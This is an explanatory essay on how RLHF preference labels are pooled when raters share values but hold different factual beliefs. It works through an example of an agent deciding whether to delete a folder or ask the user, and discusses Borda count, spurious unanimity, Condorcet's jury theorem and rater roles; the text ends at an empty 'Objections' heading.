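# Aggregating Preference Labels When Annotators Disagree About the Facts

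## How factual beliefs enter a preference label

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgments of the models' output. A good answer is very hard to define with a formula, so developers show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and train the model toward the kind of answer people pick. OpenAI set the standard method with InstructGPT, an instruction-following model released in 2022, and ChatGPT made RLHF famous later that year. RLHF is now one stage of a longer training process, and AI models supply some of the judgments. The leading labs do not disclose the mix of human and AI judgments, but Lambert (2025) reports in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that they still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage that is hard to copy.

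A preference label records which of two AI responses a rater, the person judging them, thinks is better. Raters often disagree, sometimes because they want different things from an AI model, and sometimes because they want the same thing but believe different things about the situation. The labels alone don't show the reason for the disagreement.

### From a rater's choice to a trained model

A rater usually reads a prompt, which may be a whole conversation, and marks which of two responses they prefer. Some interfaces offer a scale instead. Anthropic's early work used eight points, from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other, with no option for a tie. Before training on these labels, the researchers reduced them to a binary choice, A or B, which discarded the strength of the preference. Lambert notes that others have done the same. The label is also relative,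 since it only marks one response as preferred to the other, and both may be wrong.

When several raters judge the same pair, someone has to combine their labels. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, treats this as a separate step that can produce either a single verdict or a percentage, both called pooled labels here. If 60 of 100 raters choose response A, the pooled label is either "A" or 60%. According to Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, many prominent deployments take the majority verdict and discard the split as noise. Coyne argues that the right choice depends on whether raters are standing in for the designers, supplying evidence, or exercising some authority of their own.

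Pooled labels cover only the pairs that raters have seen. To judge new responses, developers train a reward model, typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, a score for the response it has just processed. The usual link between scores and labels is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

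Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two responses, and $P(A \succ B)$ is the probability that a rater prefers A. This probability depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding 5 to both leaves it unchanged. Equal scores give a probability of one half.

Training looks for the scores that make the observed labels as probable as possible. Take a single pair on which 60% of raters chose A, and write P for the probability that the formula gives to A. The training procedure then minimizes

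$$-0.6 \ln P - 0.4 \ln (1 - P)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.6/P = 0.4/(1 − P), so the minimum lies at P = 0.6. In other words, the reward model fits best when its win probability matches the raters' actual win rate. Turning the Bradley-Terry formula round to solve for the gap gives

$$r_A - r_B = \ln \frac{P}{1 - P} = \ln \frac{0.6}{0.4} = 0.405$$

The target score gap is the same whether developers enter one pooled label of 60% or a hundred separate labels, 60 for A and 40 for B, so pooling happens even if nobody plans it. A real reward model fits many pairs at once, so it will seldom match this pair's target gap of 0.405 exactly. If developers enter only the majority verdict, the target probability becomes P = 1, which no finite gap can reach, and training on that pair keeps pushing the scores apart until something else stops it.

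In the last stage the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for straying too far from the model's starting behavior. Halpern and colleagues give the ideal solution, in which each response's new probability is proportional to its old probability times $e^{\beta r}$, where r is its score and β sets how strongly training favors high scores. A score gap of 0.405 therefore multiplies the odds of A over B by $1.5^{\beta}$. Suppose the model gives only these two responses and starts out equally likely to give either. With β = 1 it ends up choosing A 60% of the time, which matches the raters' split. With β = 5 it chooses A 88% of the time, and with β = 10 about 98%. A modest majority among raters can thus become near-uniform behavior in the model, and Halpern and colleagues warn that pooling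 errors that look minor in the reward model can grow in the same way.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular alternative, trains the language model on the labelled pairs without a separate reward model. It replaces the explicit reward difference with an implicit one, so it has the same pooling problem, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out.

The standard procedure treats raters as interchangeable and their conflicting labels as noisy measurements of one shared truth. Whether this simplification is harmless depends on why the labels conflict.

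### Belief and value

A factual belief is what a rater thinks is true about the situation, or how probable they think it is. A value is how good or bad a rater considers an outcome, given that it happens. In reinforcement learning, "value" means an estimate of future reward, while writers on AI alignment often use it to mean a moral principle, and Lambert observes that RLHF papers do not always distinguish the two. In the sense used for labels, a rater's value need not be moral, and can be something like how annoying they find an interruption.

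The philosopher Charles Leslie Stevenson made much the same distinction in 1944, between disagreement in belief and disagreement in attitude. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* illustrates it with two medical researchers who both want to cure a disease. They disagree about whether a proposed treatment would work, so they may disagree about whether to use it. They will probably argue about the evidence for the treatment. If they instead agree that each of two treatments may cure a different disease, but there is money for only one treatment, any remaining disagreement is about which disease should come first.

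Any choice made under uncertainty depends on both beliefs and values. *The Port-Royal Logic* (1662), which Lambert quotes, advised people to weigh "not only the good and evil in itself, but also the probability" of its happening. Expected utility theory formalizes this advice. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains it, the worth of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. When the outcomes are mostly bad, it is easier to count losses. An action's expected loss is the sum of the losses from its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability, and the action with the smaller expected loss is better.

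Raters do not do such sums in their heads, and the theory does not require it. *Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives* describes the representation theorems, which prove that anyone whose choices meet certain consistency conditions can be treated as if they had numerical beliefs and desires. Real raters will sometimes break those conditions, but the arithmetic is still the simplest way to see how a change of belief alone can change a label.

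### The folder example

An AI agent working on a user's computer must free disk space and finds a large old folder. In response A it deletes the folder, and in response B it stops and asks the user. Raters choose the better response.

Asking has a cost, because it interrupts the user and holds up the work. Call that cost 10. Deleting the folder costs nothing if a backup exists, and 100 if the folder was the only copy. The units are arbitrary; what matters is that losing the only copy is ten times as bad as an interruption. The scenario does not mention backups, so each rater has to guess. Let p be the probability, in a rater's opinion, that no backup exists. Then

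$$\text{expected loss of A} = 100 \times p + 0 \times (1 - p) = 100p$$

while the expected loss of B is 10 whatever p is. (This assumes that the user, once asked, gives the right answer.) A rater with these values should choose A when p is below 0.10 and B when it is above. That probability, at which a rater would change from one response to the other, is the rater's switching point.

Suppose 100 raters all accept the costs of 10 and 100. Sixty of them think a missing backup is unlikely, perhaps because their own computers make copies automatically. The other forty think it is more likely.

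| Raters | Believed probability of no backup (p) | Expected loss of A (delete) | Expected loss of B (ask) | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.05 | 5 | 10 | A |
| 40 | 0.30 | 30 | 10 | B |

The pooled label is 60% for A, and the reward model's target is a gap of 0.405 in favor of deleting the folder. Yet the raters all agree about what matters. If all 100 had the same p, they would all choose the same response, unless p were exactly 0.10. Each rater also labelled sensibly given their own estimate of p, so a developer who looks for bad raters to remove will not find any. The reward model's training data contain the text and the labels, but not the raters' estimates of 0.05 and 0.30.

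The example is invented and far tidier than a real batch of labels, but the effect it isolates does occur in practice. In a human study, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, 2025) found that changing what raters believed about an AI agent's abilities changed their preference labels.

### Other ways to arrive at 60/40

Researchers have long objected to treating all disagreement as noise. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) gives a typical list of what else it may reflect: ambiguous meaning, subjective interpretation, and a plurality of values. The list does not separately include disagreement between people who read the text the same way and want the same outcome but differ about the facts. It is easy to mistake these cases for one of the listed kinds, or for carelessness, and then choose the wrong remedy.

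Carelessness is in principle the easiest to tell apart, because a careless label tends not to repeat. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compares ratings that the same person gave on different occasions. In two of its cases, the AI model had merely echoed the user's words, an obvious failure that should have been rated 1. The two ratings were 1 and 47 in one case, and 1 and 91 in the other. Most likely, the rater had not read the response properly when giving the higher rating. By contrast, a rater who puts p at 0.30 should choose B both times unless they learn something in between.

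The size of a split can also help show whether carelessness caused it. Suppose all 100 raters in the folder example believed p = 0.05 and carelessness alone produced the 40 votes for B. If careless raters choose at random, it would take 80 of them to produce those votes, which is unlikely in a paid workforce with any quality checks. Unstable labels do not prove carelessness either. The same work traces another large change, of 31 points, to which side of the question the rater had in mind at the time, since refusing to engage with a sensitive topic can look either prudent or evasive.

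Ambiguous wording is harder to separate from belief. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a finding by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski about a task in which people judge whether one sentence follows from another. The items with high disagreement often had ambiguous or underspecified language, so rater error alone did not explain the disagreement. In the folder example, some raters may take "delete" to mean moving the folder to the trash, where the user can recover it, while others may take it to mean erasing the folder permanently. These raters are in effect judging two different responses, and a clearer verb would fix the problem.

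A missing sentence about backups is also a kind of underspecification, so the two cases overlap. Asking each rater what the text states can still help tell them apart. If their answers differ, the disagreement comes from the wording. If they all say the text doesn't mention backups but guess differently about whether one exists, they differ in belief.

The remaining possibility is that the raters differ in their values. Suppose every rater believes p = 0.05, but forty of them assign a loss of 300 to losing the only copy. For those forty, the expected loss from deleting is 15, which is more than the loss from asking, so they choose B. The pooled label is again 60% for A. This time the raters agree about the backup, so neither side can correct the other's belief about it.

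Many real disagreements are about both facts and values. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* attributes clinicians' disagreement over AI responses about mental health to different clinical philosophies, which averaging scores cannot reconcile. A clinical philosophy presumably includes beliefs about what helps patients as well as views about what matters most in treating them. Stevenson thought that ethical disputes nearly always involved both kinds of disagreement. In his example, a union wants a pay rise and the company opposes it, and they may also disagree about how much the cost of living has gone up and how much the company can afford.

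## What a pooled label measures when beliefs differ

The 60% for deleting the folder came from raters who agreed about how bad each outcome would be but disagreed about whether there was a backup. The number alone shows only what share of raters chose deletion. It is good evidence of which response is better if raters want the same thing and make their factual mistakes independently. If they share a misconception or want different things, the label can favor the worse response, even at 100%.

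### One split, two causes

In a second version of the example, all 100 raters think there is a 30% chance that no backup exists, and all rate the harm of losing an only copy at 100. But sixty of them hate being interrupted and rate the harm of being asked at 40, while the other forty still rate it at 10.

| Version | Raters | p | Expected loss of A (delete) | Expected loss of B (ask) | Switching point | Label |
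|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60 | 0.05 | 5 | 10 | 0.10 | A |
| First | 40 | 0.30 | 30 | 10 | 0.10 | B |
| Second | 60 | 0.30 | 30 | 40 | 0.40 | A |
| Second | 40 | 0.30 | 30 | 10 | 0.10 | B |

Both versions give the reward model the same 60%, but the raters would react differently to evidence. Suppose the developer learns that 30% of such folders have no backup, and tells the raters. In the first version, sixty raters change their minds, and all the raters now vote for asking. In the second version, nobody changes their mind, because everyone already believed it. The second group would agree only if new evidence put p below 0.10 or above 0.40, and they would still disagree about interruptions on the next pair.

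We cannot tell the two versions apart from the labels, because each label records a single comparison. A vote for A shows only that the rater's p is below their switching point, which is the burden of asking divided by the harm of losing an only copy. Each rater therefore adds one inequality but two unknowns, p and the switching point. Halpern and colleagues describe a more general limit, which is that two populations can have the same win rate on a single pair of responses but differ in how much better off, on average, one response would leave them than the other.

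With few raters, even carelessness is hard to rule out as the cause of a disagreement. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines a dataset in which three people judged each social media post, and acknowledges that a 2–1 split might only mean one person misread the post.

The common distinction between noise and signal in disagreements does not help much here. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) calls disagreement noise if it comes from mistakes or unclear guidelines, and signal if raters had to draw on their "personal belief systems and experiences". Under this distinction, developers should fix the noise and keep the signal. But the sixty raters in the first version drew on experience with their own computers, so their estimate of p would count as signal, even though a single fact about this user's backups could show it to be wrong.

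### Borda count and the size of the stakes

A reward model has to convert such labels into scores without p or the costs as inputs. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved what standard training does in this situation. They use "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's label but is missing from the reward model's input. Their examples include the rater's identity and the objective the rater was judging by, and a rater's estimate of p also fits the definition.

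Write u(a, z) for the utility of response a to a rater with hidden context z. This rater picks a over b when u(a, z) is greater than u(b, z), and the data show only the share of raters who do so, $P(a \succ b)$. Given unlimited comparisons, spread evenly over all pairs, and a separate score for each response, the learned scores rank the n responses in the order of

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_b P(a \succ b)$$

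where a response counts as beating itself half the time. This is the Borda count, named after an eighteenth-century voting rule. It is a response's average win rate against the whole field.

The proof is short. At the best fit, nudging any one score leaves the training loss unchanged, which is possible only if each response's predicted wins add up to its actual wins:

$$\sum_b P(a \succ b) = \sum_b \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_a - r_b)}}$$

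The right-hand side grows with $r_a$, so a response with more wins must have a higher score. Halpern and colleagues trace the identity to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

With only two responses, the Borda count follows the majority and ignores the size of the losses raters expect, so A (deleting) wins in the first version of the folder example. Sixty raters expect deleting to cause a loss 5 smaller than asking would, and forty expect a loss 20 larger. Averaged over all the raters, the expected loss is 15 for A (0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 30) and 10 for B (asking), so the response with the higher score also has the higher expected loss.

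That average is the loss at the raters' mean belief, p = 0.15, rather than at the real probability. If the real probability is 0.05, the sixty were right and deleting was the better choice, but the labels no longer contain the numbers needed to compare the two.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the same loss of information with a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid program for low-income students. Their feedback trains the chatbot to mention the grants less, which slightly benefits them but seriously harms the students who need the money. The researchers prove that no method using only comparisons, however many, can always recover the ranking by average utility.

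Their own, more modest remedy replaces each response's single score with a spread of possible scores, which at least shows where hidden context matters. They tested it on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The visible text explained 0.89 of the variation in utility for the helpfulness labels, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels, and 0.53 when they mixed the two. A developer can tell from a low figure that something is missing, but not whether it is a belief or a value.

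With three or more responses, the Borda count can also depart from the majority. For example, the first version could also include a response C, in which the agent asks the user in a long-winded way that costs 12 instead of 10. The sixty raters would then rank the responses A, B, C, and the forty would rank them B, C, A.

| Response | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average win rate against the others |
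|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (delete) | – | 60 | 60 | 60% |
| B (ask) | 40 | – | 100 | 70% |
| C (ask at length) | 40 | 0 | – | 20% |

B now has the best average, and its fitted Bradley-Terry score is 0.31 higher than A's, although 60 of the 100 raters still choose A over B. No rater has changed their mind. Less careful deletions would have increased A's lead instead. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives a similar example with favorite colors, in which three out of five people put blue first but the Borda count picks red.

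Halpern and colleagues think this sensitivity matters in practice, because language models produce many near-copies of the same answer, and the number of copies depends partly on chance in sampling. If developers first reduce each pair to its majority verdict, they get Copeland's voting rule instead, which scores each response by how many head-to-head contests it wins. A still ranks first in the table above under this rule, because it wins both of its contests.

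Since 2025, several groups have worked out how much welfare this kind of pooling can lose. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) defines a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers. The bounds depend on how reliably people pick the response they like better, written here as η. If each person makes one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least about η/2 for some populations. Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a model to win at least half of its head-to-head comparisons with any alternative, achieves that minimum. RLHF's distortion is at least about η, and it can grow exponentially in η when training must also keep the model close to its starting behavior.

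Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) give an example in *The Sign Estimator* in which 70% of users mildly prefer option 1, with a utility advantage of 1, and the other 30% strongly prefer the alternative. Choices are a little random, so the mild group picks option 1 about 73% of the time, and the strong group almost never does. Option 1 still gets 51% of the votes (0.7 × 0.73), however much the minority stands to lose. They also find that, under certain assumptions about the data, standard training gives a user less weight the more predictable that user's choices are. They add that the ignored users may have "the most informed opinion". In the folder example, that could be a rater who knows how often backups fail.

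Pooled labels can also form a cycle. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) consider three responses, A, B and C. Two thirds of raters prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Each preference requires a score gap of ln 2, so the three gaps add up to 2.08. But score gaps around a cycle always add up to zero, so no set of scores fits all three preferences.

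Differences in belief are enough to make majority preferences cyclic. Suppose a machine has one of three faults, each with its own repair, and all the raters want only to get it working. If a third of them rank the faults 1, 2, 3 by likelihood, a third 2, 3, 1, and a third 3, 1, 2, then when they vote on which repair to try first, a majority prefers repair 1 to repair 2, repair 2 to repair 3, and repair 3 to repair 1.

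Dong and colleagues cite a more reassuring result from Xiao and colleagues, that RLHF does respect pairwise majorities if only one person judges each comparison, as in most real datasets. This offers little reassurance when annotators disagree about facts, because the "majority" for each comparison is then whatever the one sampled rater happened to believe.

*Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) shows that other training losses correspond to other voting rules, so developers can choose a rule other than the Borda count. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, propose changing the data instead, because a plain label gives a corrected medical error the same weight as a corrected spelling mistake. They asked five raters how much each would pay to swap one response for the other, on more than 25,000 pairs. Each judgment took roughly 6–10% longer than an ordinary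 label, and scores trained on these amounts predicted new amounts with 56% less squared error than scores trained on plain choices.

In the first version of the folder example, this method would recover the stakes. The sixty raters would pay 5 to get A and the forty would pay 20 to get B, which averages 5 in favor of B and matches the difference between 15 and 10. But we can't infer a rater's probability and loss from an offer of 20, because a rater with p = 0.15 and a loss of 200 would offer the same amount.

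*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) has the same difficulty. It proposes estimating each person's preferences separately and then combining them under an explicit rule, such as maximizing total welfare subject to a limit on the harm to any one person. This is an attractive way to settle the real conflict of interests in the second version of the example. In the first version, the limit would treat an expected loss as a harm, whether or not the rater is right to expect it. All these proposals represent a person's utility for a response as one number, so a mistaken belief about backups counts as much as a dislike of interruptions.

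### Unanimity from opposite beliefs

A unanimous vote can mean very little when people differ in both beliefs and values, though theorists usually treat unanimity as the easy case. Halpern and colleagues call it "the strongest possible consensus signal" and count it as a failure when a reward model overrides a unanimous preference.

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, illustrate the point with a duel. Two gentlemen agree to fight, although either can back down. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0, and losing, which is fatal, at −5. For a man who thinks he will win with probability q, the duel is worth q − 5(1 − q), which is positive only if q is above 5/6, or about 83%. Each man is at least 85% sure of winning, so both prefer to fight. Their probabilities add up to at least 170%, so at least one of them is badly wrong. Whoever wins,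 the two payoffs add up to −4.

Agreement of this kind, which arises only because differences in belief and in value cancel out, is called spurious unanimity. Economists still find new cases, such as one in *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (Nakada, Nitzan and Ui, 2025), where supporters and opponents of an amendment all vote to require a two-thirds majority because each side expects to have more than two thirds of the votes.

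Gilboa and colleagues also recall an example by the decision theorist Howard Raiffa that is closer to labelling. Each expert on a panel gives probabilities and utilities. Every expert can prefer option a to option b even though the panel's average probabilities and average utilities favor b. Raiffa thought b was the right choice in that case.

A third version of the folder example works the same way. Asking carries a penalty of 10 for everyone. Half the raters think a missing backup is unlikely but would be disastrous, and the other half think it is quite likely but would not be very serious.

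| Raters | p | Loss of an only copy | Expected loss of A (delete) | Expected loss of B (ask) | Label | Expected loss of A at p = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.05 | 100 | 5 | 10 | A | 25 |
| Half | 0.45 | 20 | 9 | 10 | A | 5 |

Every rater chooses A, so the reward model receives the strongest possible label in favor of deleting. Yet at the mean belief of 0.25, a pair of raters, one from each half, faces a total expected loss of 30 from deleting and 20 from asking. A developer who reviews only the comparisons on which raters disagree would miss this one. Collecting the amounts raters would pay for their choice does not help either, since the first half would pay 5 to get A and the second half would pay 1.

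Deleting may still be right. For the same pair of raters, the total expected loss from deleting is 120p, so deleting is better if the real probability is below 1/6. Gilboa and colleagues likewise argue only that the men's agreement is no reason for anyone else to approve of the duel, not that the duel should not take place. They think society should follow a unanimous preference only when people also agree on the probabilities.

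The general argument comes from Mongin (2015), *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*. Someone who decides on behalf of a group needs reasons for the decision, and the group's preference is not in itself a reason, so the decider has to look at why people hold it. If their reasons contradict each other and don't show which to accept, their agreement gives the decider no reason to choose or reject the option. In Mongin's example, everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to its rich neighbor. Some want it because they expect it to sweep away the old way of life, while the rest expect the old way of life to survive and want a little extra convenience. Mongin concludes that an organization willing to pay for the bridge should not use their agreement to justify building it.

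One objection is that this lets officials overrule what everybody wants. Mongin answers by distinguishing preferring from deciding. He holds that a citizens' vote is legitimate because the decision is theirs to make, even if their agreement is spurious. So the argument applies most strongly to raters whose job is to supply evidence, and much less to raters with real authority over the outcome. Following every unanimous preference also causes a problem, however. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) recounts that a group that does so while also maximizing expected utility ends up with a dictator whenever its members' beliefs differ.

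Even agreement about a probability can mislead. Mongin imagines an urn with many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back, then say whether the number of white balls drawn is more likely odd or even. Someone who draws a white ball expects that the other person drew a black one, so they say odd. If both say odd, an observer can work out that both drew white, so the number is two, which is even. The problem goes away once the two people hear each other's answers and think again, but raters who label separately don't hear each other's answers.

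### When a majority finds the truth

Pooling works well if raters want the same thing and their factual errors are independent. The Marquis de Condorcet worked out the mathematics in 1785. Suppose that, given the facts and the shared costs, one response is right, and that each of 101 raters picks it with probability 0.6, whatever the others do. The majority then picks it with probability

$$\sum_{k=51}^{101} \binom{101}{k} \, 0.6^k \, 0.4^{101-k} \approx 0.98$$

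Eleven such raters would get it right about 75% of the time, and three only 65%.

In this case a pooled label of 60% measures how accurate the individual raters are, and badly understates how likely A is to be the better response. If 61 of the 101 raters choose A, and both responses seemed equally plausible beforehand, the odds that A is better are $1.5^{21}$, or about 5,000 to 1. Keeping the majority verdict and discarding the split is then right.

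The result depends heavily on the raters' errors being independent. Suppose 41 of the 101 raters rely on the same assumption, such as that computers back themselves up automatically, and that it holds in 60% of cases. When it fails, 51 of the other 60 raters would have to be right to outvote them, which almost never happens. The majority is then right about 60% of the time, no better than a single rater. Even if only 21 raters share the assumption, the majority is right about 71% of the time, compared with 98% when errors are independent. And if a common misconception leaves each rater with only a 40% chance of being right, the majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time, and adding more raters lowers that further.

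A majority label also does not reflect how far apart the estimates are, which is harmless only if they are distributed in certain ways. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard training recovers the ranking by average utility if hidden context acts like random noise with the same distribution for every response. The folder example fails this condition because doubt about the backup affects only the response that deletes. Aouad and colleagues require only that raters' utilities lie symmetrically around the average, as long as training follows the majority on each pair. In simulations with AI-generated personas, where they did not impose symmetry, their method disagreed with the population's average preferences 8% of the time, compared with 12% for standard RLHF.

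Estimates of a small probability are rarely symmetric, because they can't go below zero but a few worried people can go far above it. In the first version of the folder example, the median estimate is 0.05 and the mean is 0.15. The switching point lies between them, so they favor different labels, and the majority vote follows the median. Whether the median is closer to the truth than the mean depends on why the other forty raters are more worried. They may have lost files this way before, or they may just be nervous.

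## Deciding whose view of the facts should count

A developer who finds out how often such folders really lack a backup has to decide what the labels are for before telling the raters and collecting the labels again. Correcting the raters makes sense if the labels are supposed to show which response is better given the facts. The correction may be irrelevant if the labels are supposed to apply company policy or record what the public currently thinks.

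### Three roles for raters

Coyne distinguishes three roles that raters can play, which he calls extension, evidence and authority.

In extension, raters apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to judge. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT to their own preferences, and they tended to turn away applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. A rater in this role should copy the designers' factual beliefs as well as their preferences. If the designers think that 30% of such folders have no backup, a rater who assumes 5% has made a mistake, and the designers can overrule the label. Disagreement among raters is then noise around a single target, so a majority vote is usually enough. But if the designers are wrong about backups, raters who know better have no reason to say so.

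Raters in the evidence role tell the designers something they don't already know. If this is a fact about the world, the designers should choose raters for their expertise or first-hand experience, and may leave out everyone else. Someone who repairs computers for a living, for example, has probably seen more missing backups than a random member of the public. The designers can give these raters information the raters lack, but it would be irrational for the designers to ignore a label just because they disagree with it, since the label is itself a reason to think they may be wrong. Coyne thinks Condorcet's argument can justify pooling the labels by majority vote.

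When raters also serve as evidence of what a community believes or prefers, the designers need a representative sample and should keep the percentage, because they are measuring the spread of opinion. Whether to correct a factual mistake depends on the exact question. A survey of what people think today should include their misconceptions, but to learn what people would want if they knew the backup rate, the designers have to tell them the rate first.

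In the authority role, raters settle a question because of who they are, whether or not they know more than the designers. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature". They must be a random or representative selection of the population, and the designers must agree to be bound by the result. The usual reason for giving the public this role is that reasonable people disagree deeply about norms. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, explain that such disagreement makes us unsure what is right, and perhaps whether there is a single right thing to do. A disagreement about whether a folder has a backup doesn't raise this problem, because someone can check.

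Designers can presumably brief such a panel on the facts before it decides, as officials brief a legislature. But if the designers overrule it afterward, or remove members who disagree with them, it loses the independence that gave it authority. Pooling becomes a question of fairness, and Coyne treats majority rule as a starting point that still needs a moral argument.

Some roles can be combined. A jury has authority partly because its members are drawn at random and partly because juries tend to get the facts right. But extension and authority are incompatible, because a project can't select raters for agreeing with the company and also present them as the public's representatives. Many projects never decide which role their raters have. OpenAI told its raters to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which leaves open whether a rater should apply company policy,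 their own standards or the community's. In the folder example, one rater might then estimate the backup rate as the company would, while another might base the estimate on their own laptop. Coyne suggests that such vague instructions may partly explain why raters agree so little.

### Splitting the label

A single preference label can mix questions that call for different roles. Coyne therefore recommends splitting annotation into separate dimensions and choosing a role for each based on the kind of standard behind the question. Whether a medication dose is correct calls for evidence, because the answer doesn't depend on what anyone believes. The question of whether a phrase is offensive calls for evidence about preferences, since the answer depends on what a community thinks. Extension or authority is appropriate when reasonable people persistently disagree and no standard settles the matter.

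In the folder example, the chance that no backup exists is a matter of evidence. The developer doesn't need a representative panel for this, and records from similar computers would be better than any vote. No record can show how bad an interruption is compared with a lost folder, so that comparison could go to a panel with authority. (A developer who only wants to satisfy its own customers could treat it as evidence about their preferences and survey them instead.)

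The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes a November 2025 forum in which 503 people from the United States and India discussed AI agents. Participants were cautious about letting agents handle medical or financial tasks, but more open to it if the agent had to get approval before finalizing an action. This favors asking when the stakes are high, but a developer can't infer from it how many interruptions people would accept to save one folder.

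Suppose the records put the chance of no backup at 0.30, and a panel of 100 judges only the costs. If they rate the costs as in the second version of the example, sixty put an interruption at 40 and forty put it at 10. Deleting has an expected loss of 30, so a majority vote favors it. The average cost of an interruption, however, is

$$0.6 \times 40 + 0.4 \times 10 = 28$$

which is slightly less than 30, so a rule that minimizes the average loss favors asking. The disagreement has survived the split, but it is now openly about interruptions and about whether to count heads or add up costs. A panel member's false belief about backups can no longer affect the outcome.

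Splitting the label into dimensions adds work, because each dimension may need its own raters, instructions and checks, and someone has to decide how much each one counts in the final score. Coyne points out that an ordinary overall label already contains a hidden weighting of these dimensions. He would go through the same three roles again to decide who sets the weights.

### The case for informed preferences

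Many projects will continue to collect overall preferences, some of which rest on false beliefs. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, describes a person who values smoking because they wrongly believe it has a negligible effect on their health, and who would not otherwise smoke. Should an AI system help this person smoke? He leaves the question open, but his account of values shows why it arises. People want many things as means to something else, so what they want depends on what they think will follow. In a simplified form, the value V of an outcome o is

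$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_i \left[P(x_i \mid o) - P(x_i \mid \neg o)\right]\left[V(x_i) - V(\neg x_i)\right]$$

Here r(o) is the value of the outcome o for its own sake, and each term in the sum covers one possible consequence. The first bracket is how much the person thinks o raises the probability of that consequence, and the second is how much better or worse the consequence would make things.

Suppose, for illustration, that the smoker gets 10 units of pleasure from smoking and rates serious illness as 100 units worse than health. If they believe smoking raises the chance of illness by one percentage point, smoking is worth 10 − 1 = 9 to them. If it really raises the chance by 30 points, smoking is worth 10 − 30 = −20 by their own standards, so they should want to stop, even though how much they care about pleasure and health hasn't changed.

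The economist John Harsanyi argued in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour* (1982) that people's true preferences should count, rather than their manifest ones. Manifest preferences are those that show in a person's behavior, including any that come from factual errors, careless reasoning or strong emotion. True preferences are the ones the person would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in a suitable state of mind. Harsanyi thought it absurd that we should be as obliged to satisfy people's utterly unreasonable wants as their reasonable ones. He also insisted that a person's own preferences must be the final test of what is good for them. His definition is meant to respect both points by correcting the person's errors without replacing their goals.

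Harsanyi later called these informed preferences. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* (1992), he imagines a patient, Ron, who asks for drug B although only drug A works against his type of pneumonia. Ron wants to recover, so his informed preference is for A. Informed people can still make unusual choices. Most patients in great pain would want to keep taking painkillers, but Freud refused strong ones in his last illness because he preferred to think clearly. Harsanyi would have us accept such a choice if the patient has considered the facts carefully. The same reasoning supports telling raters the backup rate and then accepting their labels, however much they dislike interruptions.

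In their position paper *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) go further and argue that developers should measure accuracy with calibration tests and forecasting scores instead of relying on raters' preferences. People say they want an AI model to be factually correct, but when they compare answers they reward the one that feels right given what they already believe, so widespread misconceptions pass into the model. Kazeev and Phan cite surveys in which typical respondents in rich countries underestimated the share of the world's children who are vaccinated and overestimated extreme poverty. They consider asking people what they would prefer if a belief of theirs turned out to be false only a partial improvement, because existing beliefs can distort the answer and accuracy still depends on what people prefer.

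The Brier score, a standard forecasting measure, shows how this could work. It is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. If 30% of folders have no backup, an agent that always puts the chance at 0.05 has an average score of

$$0.3 \times (1 - 0.05)^2 + 0.7 \times (0 - 0.05)^2 = 0.2725$$

An agent that says 0.30 scores 0.21, even if every rater finds 0.05 more plausible.

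A separate accuracy score does not repair the preference labels, though. An agent could learn to estimate the chance at 0.30 and still learn to delete, because sixty raters who believed it was 0.05 rewarded deletion. The project also has to keep those beliefs out of the labels, by splitting the question or telling the raters the facts. An accuracy score also cannot determine the goal. Kazeev and Phan acknowledge that someone has to decide which outcome matters, and that if people dispute the goal, choosing it is a legitimate question of values.

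### Objections

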